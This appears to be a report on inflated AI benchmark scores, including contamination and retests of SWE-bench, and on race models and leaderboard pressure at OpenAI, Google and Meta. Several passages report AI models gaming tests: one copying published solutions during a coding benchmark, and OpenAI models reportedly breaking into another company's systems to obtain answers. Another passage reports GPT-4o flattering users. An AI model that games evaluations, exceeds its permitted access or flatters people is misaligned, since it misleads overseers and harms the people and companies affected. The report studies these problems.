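Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to estimate the share. They revealed each task description to a model bit by bit, without the code, and human experts judged whether the model produced details it had not yet been given. Each model did so for more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed. For more than 18% of tasks, the models reproduced parts of the fix or the tests, which are much harder to guess.

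OpenAI concluded that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". This may be true of the last few points, but the audit provides little evidence about the rise from 33% to 75%.

### Four causes of an inflated score

Contamination is often accidental, because the public code in models' training data includes these projects with their bugs already fixed. It becomes gaming if a developer adds the answers on purpose, or knowingly leaves them in to raise the score. OpenAI's audit found no evidence of intent at any of the three companies. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen the tasks, and developers have since continued to advertise scores on tests they know are contaminated. Ganhotra points out that in April 2026 OpenAI added a footnote to GPT-5.5's score on a similar test to say that labs had seen evidence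 of memorisation. The footnote makes the practice more honest, but most people who see the score will not read it.

A developer can also tune a model to the test by training it on very similar tasks, or by trying several versions and publishing the best, as Meta did with its private variants on Chatbot Arena. Practice on Python bug reports is ordinary training if it makes a model better at programming in general, but it is gaming if the improvement disappears on other work.

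Extra computation and favourable settings can raise a score without any change to the model. A model needs a scaffold, software that lets it open files, run commands and try again after a mistake. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks on an easier version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, improved its scaffold and raised its limits on computation.

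Developers have also left out tasks that would not run on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks would score about 71.5% on all 500 if it failed every missing one. The real effect is probably much smaller, since Epoch AI estimates that its omission of 16 tasks would change one model's score by only 0.1 points. Choices like these are legitimate if the developer discloses them and customers can use the model in the same way. A developer would be gaming the test if it gave its own model the best scaffold and compared it with a rival running on a poor one.

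Faulty grading can lower scores when strict tests reject good work, as in OpenAI's audit, or raise them when weak tests accept bad work. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on bugs in compilers, the programs that turn code into a form computers can run. Among one AI agent's fixes for bugs newer than the models, experts judged that every fix that passed the tests was invalid.

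A grading flaw is not gaming by the developer, but someone may exploit it, including the model itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that had internet access during a coding test and copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. In July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems to get the answers, which was gaming by the models rather than by their developer.

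### Old retests on ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers worried about overused tests long before SWE-bench, and early studies were fairly reassuring. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark, following the original method as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. A study led by Rebecca Roelofs that year compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little sign that competitors had fitted their entries to the public part of the test. The inflated public scores that some Kaggle users had complained about seem to have been exceptions.

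These results may not carry over to language models, because language models differ in how much of a test was in their training data. Most ImageNet models were trained on the same photographs, which did not include the test photographs.

### New retests of language models

Chen and colleagues altered the code in SWE-bench Verified without changing what it did. They renamed files and functions, reordered parts of the code, rewrote passages near the bugs and reworded the bug reports. All four models they tested did worse on the altered version than on the original.

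| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The researchers tested the Gemini model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its drop is not comparable with the other models' drops. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.1 swapped places, but they had been less than three points apart.

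Renaming caused most of the drop. Models could no longer go straight to a familiar file, and spent most of their extra effort exploring. On one task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but produced the same fix. Strange names might simply make any code harder to work with. To test this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and it solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This weakly supports memory as the explanation. The model solved only 19 of these tasks, so a drop proportional to the earlier one would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

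Even on disguised code, DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved twice the share of tasks that GPT-4o had in 2024. Better scaffolds and any remaining memory of the original code may explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed tasks instead of disguising them. They assumed that developers train on recent copies of popular projects, so they dropped tasks whose fixes were still in a project's code when a model's training data ended. This left 174 tasks for most models. The scores of the top ten entries fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values, but their order stayed the same apart from ties.

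The best entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the suspect tasks were removed, and contamination probably caused less than half of that drop. The remaining tasks were harder on average, with 14% taking an engineer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the original set. That change alone would have lowered the score to about 76.3% if the entry had solved each level of difficulty at its old rate. Wu and colleagues also found that removing the suspect tasks cut a 2023 model's score by 42.5% but a 2025 model's by only 5.2%, so newer models seem to depend less on having seen the answers.

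Outside programming, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 open models on original and paraphrased questions from four well-known tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. The method could detect cheating, since two models that researchers had deliberately trained on the answers to a school mathematics test fell 10 and 17 places on that test when the wording changed.

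Those 47 models were older and ranged from very weak to fairly strong. With such a wide range, the correlation can stay high even if the best two or three swap places. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also reports that rewording questions exposed weaknesses in models but largely kept their order. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words with synonyms barely changed the order on MMLU but changed it noticeably more on two other tests.

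Scores on old public questions are therefore usually too high, but a large gap between two models is probably real. A gap of two or three points may not be, and the scores of developers competing for first place are often that close.

### The short life of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI, but it withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher audited the 731 public tasks and judged 27.4% to be broken, while engineers in a separate review put the figure at 34.1%. The engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was weak tests, which could let an incomplete fix pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly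 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, then repaired it. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking suspect tasks. Whenever they rewrote a task's instructions, another engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. They fixed 391 tasks and removed 89, together about two thirds of the original set.

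On the repaired test, which the researchers released in October 2026, the best system solved all but four tasks (99.4%). Part of the increase came from fairer instructions, because faults in the test had caused some of the earlier failures. Of the 27 tasks whose repaired instructions the researchers examined, 18 were tasks that no system had solved before the repair. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18.

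The repaired benchmark still separates weaker systems, which score as low as 87.2%, and a set of 51 hard tasks spreads the scores more widely. The benchmark does not show which of the top few systems is best, and Dan and colleagues accept that small score differences between the strongest systems do not reflect differences in ability. They blocked internet access during the test, but some models may still have memorised the original fixes, which are older than the models.

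The choice of scaffold mattered less for strong models than it had for GPT-4. Dan and colleagues ran three open models on three scaffolds each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the weakest.

### Hidden and fresh questions

One remedy is to keep some of the tasks secret. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 731 public tasks, 276 from the private code of start-ups, and 858 held back. The held-back tasks resemble the public ones but come from other projects. If a model solved 80% of the public tasks and only 60% of the held-back ones, the difference would roughly measure how inflated its public score was.

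The private start-up tasks are less useful for this purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly beat GPT-5 on the public tasks (42.7% to 41.8%) but lost on the private ones (9.1% to 15.7%). Every model did much worse on the private tasks, so they were evidently harder, and GPT-5 may have been better at hard tasks.

Keeping test tasks secret has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check hidden tasks for the kind of flaws that OpenAI found in public ones. As on Chatbot Arena, a company that hosts its own model also receives the questions, so organisers have to trust its staff not to use them. Hidden sets are often small, too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would typically score five or six percentage points too high or too low on a set of 76 by chance.

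Another remedy is to keep adding new questions. *SWE-rebench* (2025) gathers recent GitHub problems automatically and runs every model with the same scaffold and instructions. Its leaderboard marks results that leaked tasks may have affected. These measures deal with both contamination and favourable settings, although a model might have scored higher with a scaffold designed for it.

### Submission limits and the Ladder

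Hiding the answers does not prevent gaming if competitors can submit as often as they like, because each score reveals a little about the answers. For example, a competitor who knows nothing could submit 100 sets of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and see each score. By luck, some sets will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The competitor reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then chooses the most common answer to each question across all 100 sets. These combined answers will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other.

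Organisers can slow this down by limiting submissions. ImageNet allowed two a week. In 2015 its organisers found that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used some 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in under six months, roughly four times the limit. Baidu had meanwhile announced a record score. The organisers barred the team for a year.

The Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, limits what each submission reveals. The leaderboard changes a team's score only when a new entry beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Suppose the margin is one point and a team's best score is 80. If its next entry scores 80.6, the leaderboard still shows 80, and the team does not learn that it did slightly better. If the entry scores 81.4, the leaderboard shows 81. The competitor with the random guesses would get almost no feedback. Blum and Hardt proved that,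 with a suitable margin, the published best score stays close to the true one even after very many entries. The drawback is that small but genuine improvements go unrecorded.

Neither method could have protected SWE-bench Verified from gaming. Its tasks and tests are public, so developers can run them privately as many times as they want and announce whichever result they prefer.

### Audit trails

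Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would also report the problems human reviewers found in the benchmark, the unstated details its tests require, and their own checks for leaks. They would score any cleaner subset of tasks separately. A buyer might then see that a model solved 79% of all tasks but 75% of those with no sign of contamination.

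OpenAI's two audits fell short of this standard because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore cannot remove the tasks it judged faulty or check whether they agree with its verdicts. Companies disclose even less about tests they write themselves. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without explaining what the benchmark contained or how other companies' models scored.

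An audit trail makes inflated scores easier to spot but does not prevent them. Publishing every hidden requirement would also give the next generation of models more to memorise, so an organiser might have to wait until a test is nearly obsolete before releasing everything.

### FrontierMath and FrontierCode

Models also reach near-maximum scores on tests whose questions are mostly unpublished. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps largely private. When Epoch launched its most difficult tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, so its models' scores should be treated with some caution. Even so, a rise this large on problems not on the public web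 is hard to attribute to contamination, and it suggests that much of the improvement on public tests is real too.

In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change, a stricter standard than passing the project's tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November. If scores rise as fast as they did on SWE-Bench Pro, developers will need another replacement by mid-2027.

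## What models and experiments predict when rivals see each other's scores

Public benchmark scores and Arena ratings show developers how far they are ahead of or behind their rivals. Mathematical models suggest that knowing this can make competitors take more or fewer risks, depending mainly on how close their scores are and how much a small lead is worth. In laboratory experiments, people who see their rank often work harder, and some pay to inflate their own scores.

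### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

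A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, that point is enough to beat any rival that stays fully safe. If they range from 0 to 40, it seldom changes the winner.

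Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the winner would choose under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, the results are:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 and µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | µ/(2e) | 0% |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(1 + e) | 8% |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ/e | 23% |

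With five teams instead of two, the risks would be 20%, 33% and 45%. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

Suppose e is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.8. If each team knows only its own capability, both choose full safety. The stronger team wins by 2.0 to 1.8, and there is no disaster. Now suppose both capabilities are public. The weaker team regards losing as no better than a disaster, so it is willing to give up all its safety to score 2.8. The stronger team then has to cut its safety to 0.2 to match that score. It still wins, because ties go to the stronger team in the model, but the chance of disaster is now 80%.

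Public knowledge makes some other pairs safer. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a leader that knows the gap is 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that knows only its own capability chooses 0.45. The danger from close races outweighs this benefit when µ is 4 and enmity is high, but it may not when µ and enmity are both low. With µ and enmity at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public.

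An AI leaderboard only partly matches the public case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It shows how a finished product performed after the developer had decided how much care to take, so rivals cannot tell whether a high score came from skill or from skipped precautions. AI developers also release new models every few months, so a company that comes second can lead the next time. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a race in which the first AI would be so powerful that finishing first mattered far more than it does on a leaderboard.

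### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but changed the rule for winning. They applied it to two states developing a dangerous military technology. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses for its ratings. The number m, which the researchers call decisiveness, determines how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues had assumed.

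That assumption explains why the two papers reach different conclusions about public information. Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is at its highest, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this is true only if small leads are decisive enough. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, public information is riskier when m is above about 6, and private information is riskier when m is lower. In both papers, the race is at least as dangerous when competitors know only their own capability as when they know nothing.

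The reversal happens because luck weakens the reason to cut corners in a close race. If two states know they are equally capable and m is high, a small cut in safety almost guarantees victory, so both keep cutting. When m is lower, the same cut only slightly improves the chance of winning, and both states become much more careful. When capabilities are private, most of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and fear a stronger rival, and lowering m does less to reassure them.

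Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which publicly showed that it was slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower then gave priority to a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force wrongly believed it was far behind, and the United States built up its arsenal quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A reliable public count might have prevented some of this buildup. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

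In the basic version of the model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's technology cause harm too, the risk increased, because each state still bore the full burden of its own precautions while its rival shared more of the benefit. This second version fits AI developers better, because they release their systems whether or not they come first.

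### Wide and narrow leads in patent races

Decades earlier, economists had studied similar races that carried no risk of disaster. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modelled two firms competing for a patent, which goes to the first to complete a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Each firm knows how far its rival had got by the end of the previous period.

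If the firms are level and not too far from the end, both go at full speed. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, because even if it took two steps while the leader took one, it would still be behind, and the leader could see this and speed up. Once the follower drops out, the leader slows to the cheaper pace. If the gap is a single step, the follower sometimes goes at full speed and sometimes drops out, and the leader sometimes speeds up in case the follower goes at full speed.

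More up-to-date information makes a follower give up sooner. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, even the smallest lead makes the follower quit, because it can no longer catch up unnoticed. If AI companies behaved like this, a leaderboard updated daily would cause less racing than one updated yearly, except between companies that were level.

The predictions are less extreme in models where research can fail by chance. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) both model such races. In both, the leader works harder than the follower, and competition intensifies when the gap closes. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity between rivals is low but raises it when enmity is high.

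In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a version of the 1983 model on 94 people in Montreal, who ran 470 races in pairs. Players invested 0, 1 or 2 points in each round, and each received an extra point whenever both invested. The first to reach 16 points won a prize. Players saw their rival's progress before each decision.

The theory predicts that a small head start has a large effect. If both players start at zero, they should invest the maximum and finish in six rounds. If one starts two points ahead, the other should quit at once, and the leader should invest less per round and finish in 14.

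The players' average investments followed the predicted order. In the longer races, players invested 1.65 points per round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. About 95% of players who started ahead won. But players who were behind did not always quit when the theory predicted they would, so the pairs wasted money even in races where it predicted no waste.

An earlier experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo 2002), tested Harris and Vickers's model and gave the theory less support. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the contest did not come close to ending when the gap widened.

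Kassab and Xie's experiment had no group that raced without seeing the rival's progress, so it shows how people respond to the size of a gap but not whether seeing the gap makes them work harder overall. AI companies also have less reason to quit than the players did, because the loser of a patent race gets nothing, while a company with the fifth-best AI model can still sell it, perhaps at a lower price or for a task it does particularly well.

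### People who see their rank

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, compared people who saw their rank with people who did not. They recruited 585 students in France for the dull task of decoding numbers into letters. Students worked in groups of three for ten rounds of up to two minutes each, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round. Everyone received one euro per round regardless of output, and could read magazines instead of working.

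Some students saw only their own results. Others also saw the results of the other two students in their group and how often each had come first or last in earlier rounds. Two more sets of students saw their rank and could pay after each round, one set to inflate their own scores and the other to sabotage their groupmates' scores. Each point cost 5% of a round's pay.

| What students could see and do | Average items decoded | Average final score |
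|---|---|---|
| See only their own result | 23.15 | 23.15 |
| See their rank | 28.84 | 28.84 |
| See their rank and inflate their own score | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| See their rank and sabotage others | 25.51 | 25.09 |

In one experiment, seeing their rank made students decode about 25% more, although a higher rank earned them no money. It also cut the share of rounds in which a student did nothing from 7.8% to 0.6%. When students could sabotage each other, most of the increase in decoding disappeared. Sabotage destroyed few points directly, but students worked less when they knew it could happen.

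About 35% of the students who could inflate their own scores did so at least once, and about the same share of those who could sabotage others did so. Saboteurs mostly targeted the person ranked just above them or tied with them. Hard-working students were more likely to pay to inflate their own scores or sabotage others, so gaming accompanied effort rather than replacing it. When the researchers added gold medals for first place and donkey hats for last, the share of saboteurs rose to 51%, but students did not decode more.

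The results show that rank alone can lead people to game a score. This may happen less often elsewhere, because the researchers offered students the option openly and nobody punished them for using it. A developer that inflates a benchmark score risks its reputation but has far more to gain than a student in a laboratory. Sabotage has few equivalents on AI leaderboards, apart from dishonest votes against a rival.

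The higher output is evidence of racing in a limited sense, because students worked faster when they could see their rank. The experiment cannot show whether they would also have been less careful, since the computer made them correct every wrong answer before continuing. Rank also doesn't always motivate people. Charness and colleagues cite a field experiment by Barankay (2012) in which salespeople worked less hard after learning their rank, apparently because those who had expected to do better became discouraged.

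### Rewarding only what a test measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a formal model of how honest measurement can cause distortion. An employee divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a bonus for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. If the job is worthless unless the employee does both kinds of task, and the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage.

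A hypothetical developer has 100 engineers, who can improve either coding ability, which a leaderboard measures, or reliability, which it does not. Each quality equals the square root of the number of engineers working on it, and users care about the sum of the two. If the developer splits the engineers evenly, each quality is about 7.07 and the total is about 14.1. If it cares only about the leaderboard, it puts all 100 engineers on coding. The model really does get better at coding, and its score rises from 7.07 to 10, but reliability falls to 0, so the total falls from 14.1 to 10.

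This result depends on two assumptions that AI leaderboards meet only in part. The first is that work on the measured quality takes resources from the unmeasured one. If better coding also made a model more reliable, competing on the leaderboard would improve both. The second is that nothing else rewards the unmeasured quality. Customers notice many things that leaderboards miss, and they can stop paying for an unreliable product. Distortion is therefore most likely in qualities that customers cannot easily judge either, such as how a model behaves in rare emergencies.

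### Developers under one common leaderboard

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled AI developers who divide their investment among several capabilities, such as coding and writing. Each developer maximises

weighted chance of beating a rival − cost of investment

where the evaluation sets the weight of each capability and the chance is an average over all rivals. Developers that are good at the same things can end up with the same mix of capabilities, while differences in their strengths can lead them to specialise.

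One of the paper's examples has two developers and two equally weighted capabilities. Capability grows with the logarithm of investment, and each developer is four times as productive in its own speciality as in the other's. Each invests 1 unit in its speciality and nothing in the other capability. If the leaderboard stops counting the second capability, solving the same equations again shows that the first developer raises its investment in the counted capability from 1 unit to about 2.2. The second developer, whose speciality no longer counts, invests nothing.

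This extreme result is possible because developers in the model invest only to beat their rivals on the capabilities that count. Even when every capability counts, unequal weights can lead different developers to favor the same ones. In another of the paper's examples, two developers with very different strengths produced almost the same mix of capabilities when one capability had 65% of the weight.

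Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's ratings in eight categories from March 2024 to September 2026. They found little sign that developers were converging on one mix of strengths. Cohere's models, for example, remained relatively good at creative writing. But developers improved most where they were weakest. For every additional ten points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next models gained about 4.8 points more there.

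This pattern would appear if developers used leaderboards to decide what to work on, but also if large weaknesses were easier to fix or customers complained about them. Raman and colleagues accept that their data cannot show that evaluation caused the pattern. Arena scores all eight categories, so the data also cannot show whether developers neglected qualities that Arena does not score, the kind of distortion Holmström and Milgrom described.

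The model also assumes that developers care about how often they win, not about their rank. Because Arena's top models have similar ratings, a company that wanted to announce that it ranked first would have more reason to chase tiny gains, or enter extra copies of its models, than the equations imply.

In the same data, the gap between Arena's top model and the tenth fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. When competition is this close, the patent models predict the most effort, and Armstrong and colleagues predict the least safety. But a small lead seems to bring little commercial advantage. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic the researchers could match. A model with a 150-point lead wins about 70% of votes, so customers often chose models that were clearly behind.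 Usage also became more evenly spread among developers.

This market does not look very decisive in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense, and public information tends to reduce risk in less decisive races. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its customers can switch models unusually easily. Developers may also see the race as far more decisive than it looks from today's sales if they expect one of them to gain a lasting advantage by reaching some future capability first.

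### What rivals know without a leaderboard

The race models compare competitors who know each other's capabilities with competitors who do not. AI developers would know a good deal about their rivals even without a published ranking, because they can pay to use a rival's released model and test it. Closing a leaderboard would therefore not leave each team knowing only its own capability. Developers cannot test their rivals' unreleased models, but leaderboards seldom reveal those either, apart from code-named versions on Arena.

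Publishing the scores matters more for its effect on people other than rivals. Customers, investors and journalists mostly lack the time or skill to run their own tests, and if they rely on a ranking, a developer has to care about it, just as law deans had to care about law school rankings. Publication may also affect a company's staff, who can take pride in first place or feel embarrassed by tenth. The race models leave out both effects. The French experiment is closer to the effect on staff, because rank affected students' work even though it brought them no money.

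An experiment could separate the effect of knowing rivals' scores from the effect of making scores public. It would show one group of competitors their rivals' scores in private and publish the scores of a second group. If both groups worked equally fast, the information itself would be the cause, and AI developers would probably keep racing without public leaderboards. If the group with published scores worked faster or took less care, publication would have its own effect.

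## Release dates and spending at Google, OpenAI and Meta

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena. Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company should be at the top. The memo is direct evidence that a leaderboard influenced a leading developer's plans, but Altman was also worried about users and money, so it is hard to say how much the ranking mattered. It is also hard to say how much rankings mattered to Meta, which spent billions of dollars rebuilding its AI work after the disappointing launch of Llama 4.

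### Gemini 3 takes first place

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. The first score in its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, was 1,501 on Arena. VentureBeat reported that no language model had passed 1,500 before, and that the score was preliminary because it came from votes cast before the release. Hours before Google's launch, Elon Musk's xAI had announced Grok 4.1, whose stronger version scored 1,484. Under Arena's formula, a model with a 17-point lead would be expected to win about 52% of head-to-head comparisons.

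OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than a week before Google released Gemini 3 (Fortune, 2025). As with the two companies' launches in November 2024, the dates alone do not show that either of them hurried. Google announced a stronger mode of Gemini 3, Deep Think, at the same time but did not rush it out, giving it to safety testers before subscribers.

Gemini 3 would have worried OpenAI even without any leaderboard. Google put the model into its search engine on launch day. The Gemini app already had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million earlier in the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*.

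### What the "code red" memo ordered

In the December 1 memo, Altman declared a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted it to be faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user, and able to answer a wider range of questions. Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat* reports that, to free up staff, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

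The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. According to the article, Altman's top priority was to improve OpenAI's models through "better use of user signals", and he gave an example: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena." He also wanted to pause work on the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

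The *Journal*'s reporters put more weight on OpenAI's business problems. Competitors were taking market share, and Anthropic had edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients. ChatGPT's growth was slowing, and OpenAI had signed computing deals worth up to $1.4 trillion that it might not be able to pay for. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) adds that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* links the memo to a fall in ChatGPT's traffic.

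The order of events supports the commercial explanation, because OpenAI was already worried before it fell behind Gemini 3 on Arena.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, and Google's Nano Banana image generator goes viral |
| October | OpenAI executives declare a "code orange" to speed up ChatGPT's growth |
| November 12 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
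| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3, which takes first place on Arena |
| December 1 | Altman declares the "code red" |
| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

A company can declare a code red without a leaderboard prompting it. Google did so in December 2022 in response to ChatGPT, months before Chatbot Arena existed. OpenAI had also used the phrase before. Its research chief, Mark Chen, described it in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) as a way of "focusing" staff on one topic.

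OpenAI would therefore probably have reacted to Gemini 3 even without the leaderboard. The leaderboard may have had more influence on how OpenAI reacted, since Altman's top priority was a training method known to win votes on Arena.

### User signals and GPT-4o

Millions of times a day, ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and OpenAI trains its models on the choices. Arena asks its visitors the same kind of question, so a model trained to give answers that one group prefers is likely to do well with the other.

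OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. People who worked on the model told the *Journal* that early versions trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version that OpenAI put on Arena did far better than they expected, and GPT-4o then took first place with a record score. Engineers kept relying on user signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

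In the spring of 2025, OpenAI faced complaints that GPT-4o flattered people and agreed with whatever they said. Some users became delusional during long conversations with it, and families sued the company. Doctors disagree about the extent to which chatbots cause such illness rather than merely accompany it. OpenAI said it changed its training to keep user signals from having too much influence. By December, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

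This resembles the late weeks of the invented chatbot example for Goodhart's law, when the score rose and quality fell. But Arena was not the only cause. User signals also produced a large increase in ChatGPT's daily users, which OpenAI displayed on internal dashboards and celebrated at staff meetings. A company that depends on subscriptions would have wanted that increase even without Arena. When OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering, so many users objected that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The high Arena score probably reassured OpenAI about a choice that its customers were already rewarding.

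### Whether OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. The best evidence of racing in the episode is a report, in the article that Low reposted, that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so a version must have existed before the memo.

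Both accounts can be true. OpenAI may have spent months building GPT-5.2 and then released it days or weeks earlier than some of its staff wanted. The employees reportedly asked for time to improve the model, which is different from asking for more safety tests. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. An executive promoting a new product could be expected to say that, but the accounts of this launch contain no evidence against it.

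Gemini 3 still led most of Arena's leaderboards when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so if OpenAI was trying to regain first place there, it did not succeed. OpenAI instead drew attention to GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, on which GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Business school deans similarly advertise whichever rankings favor their schools.

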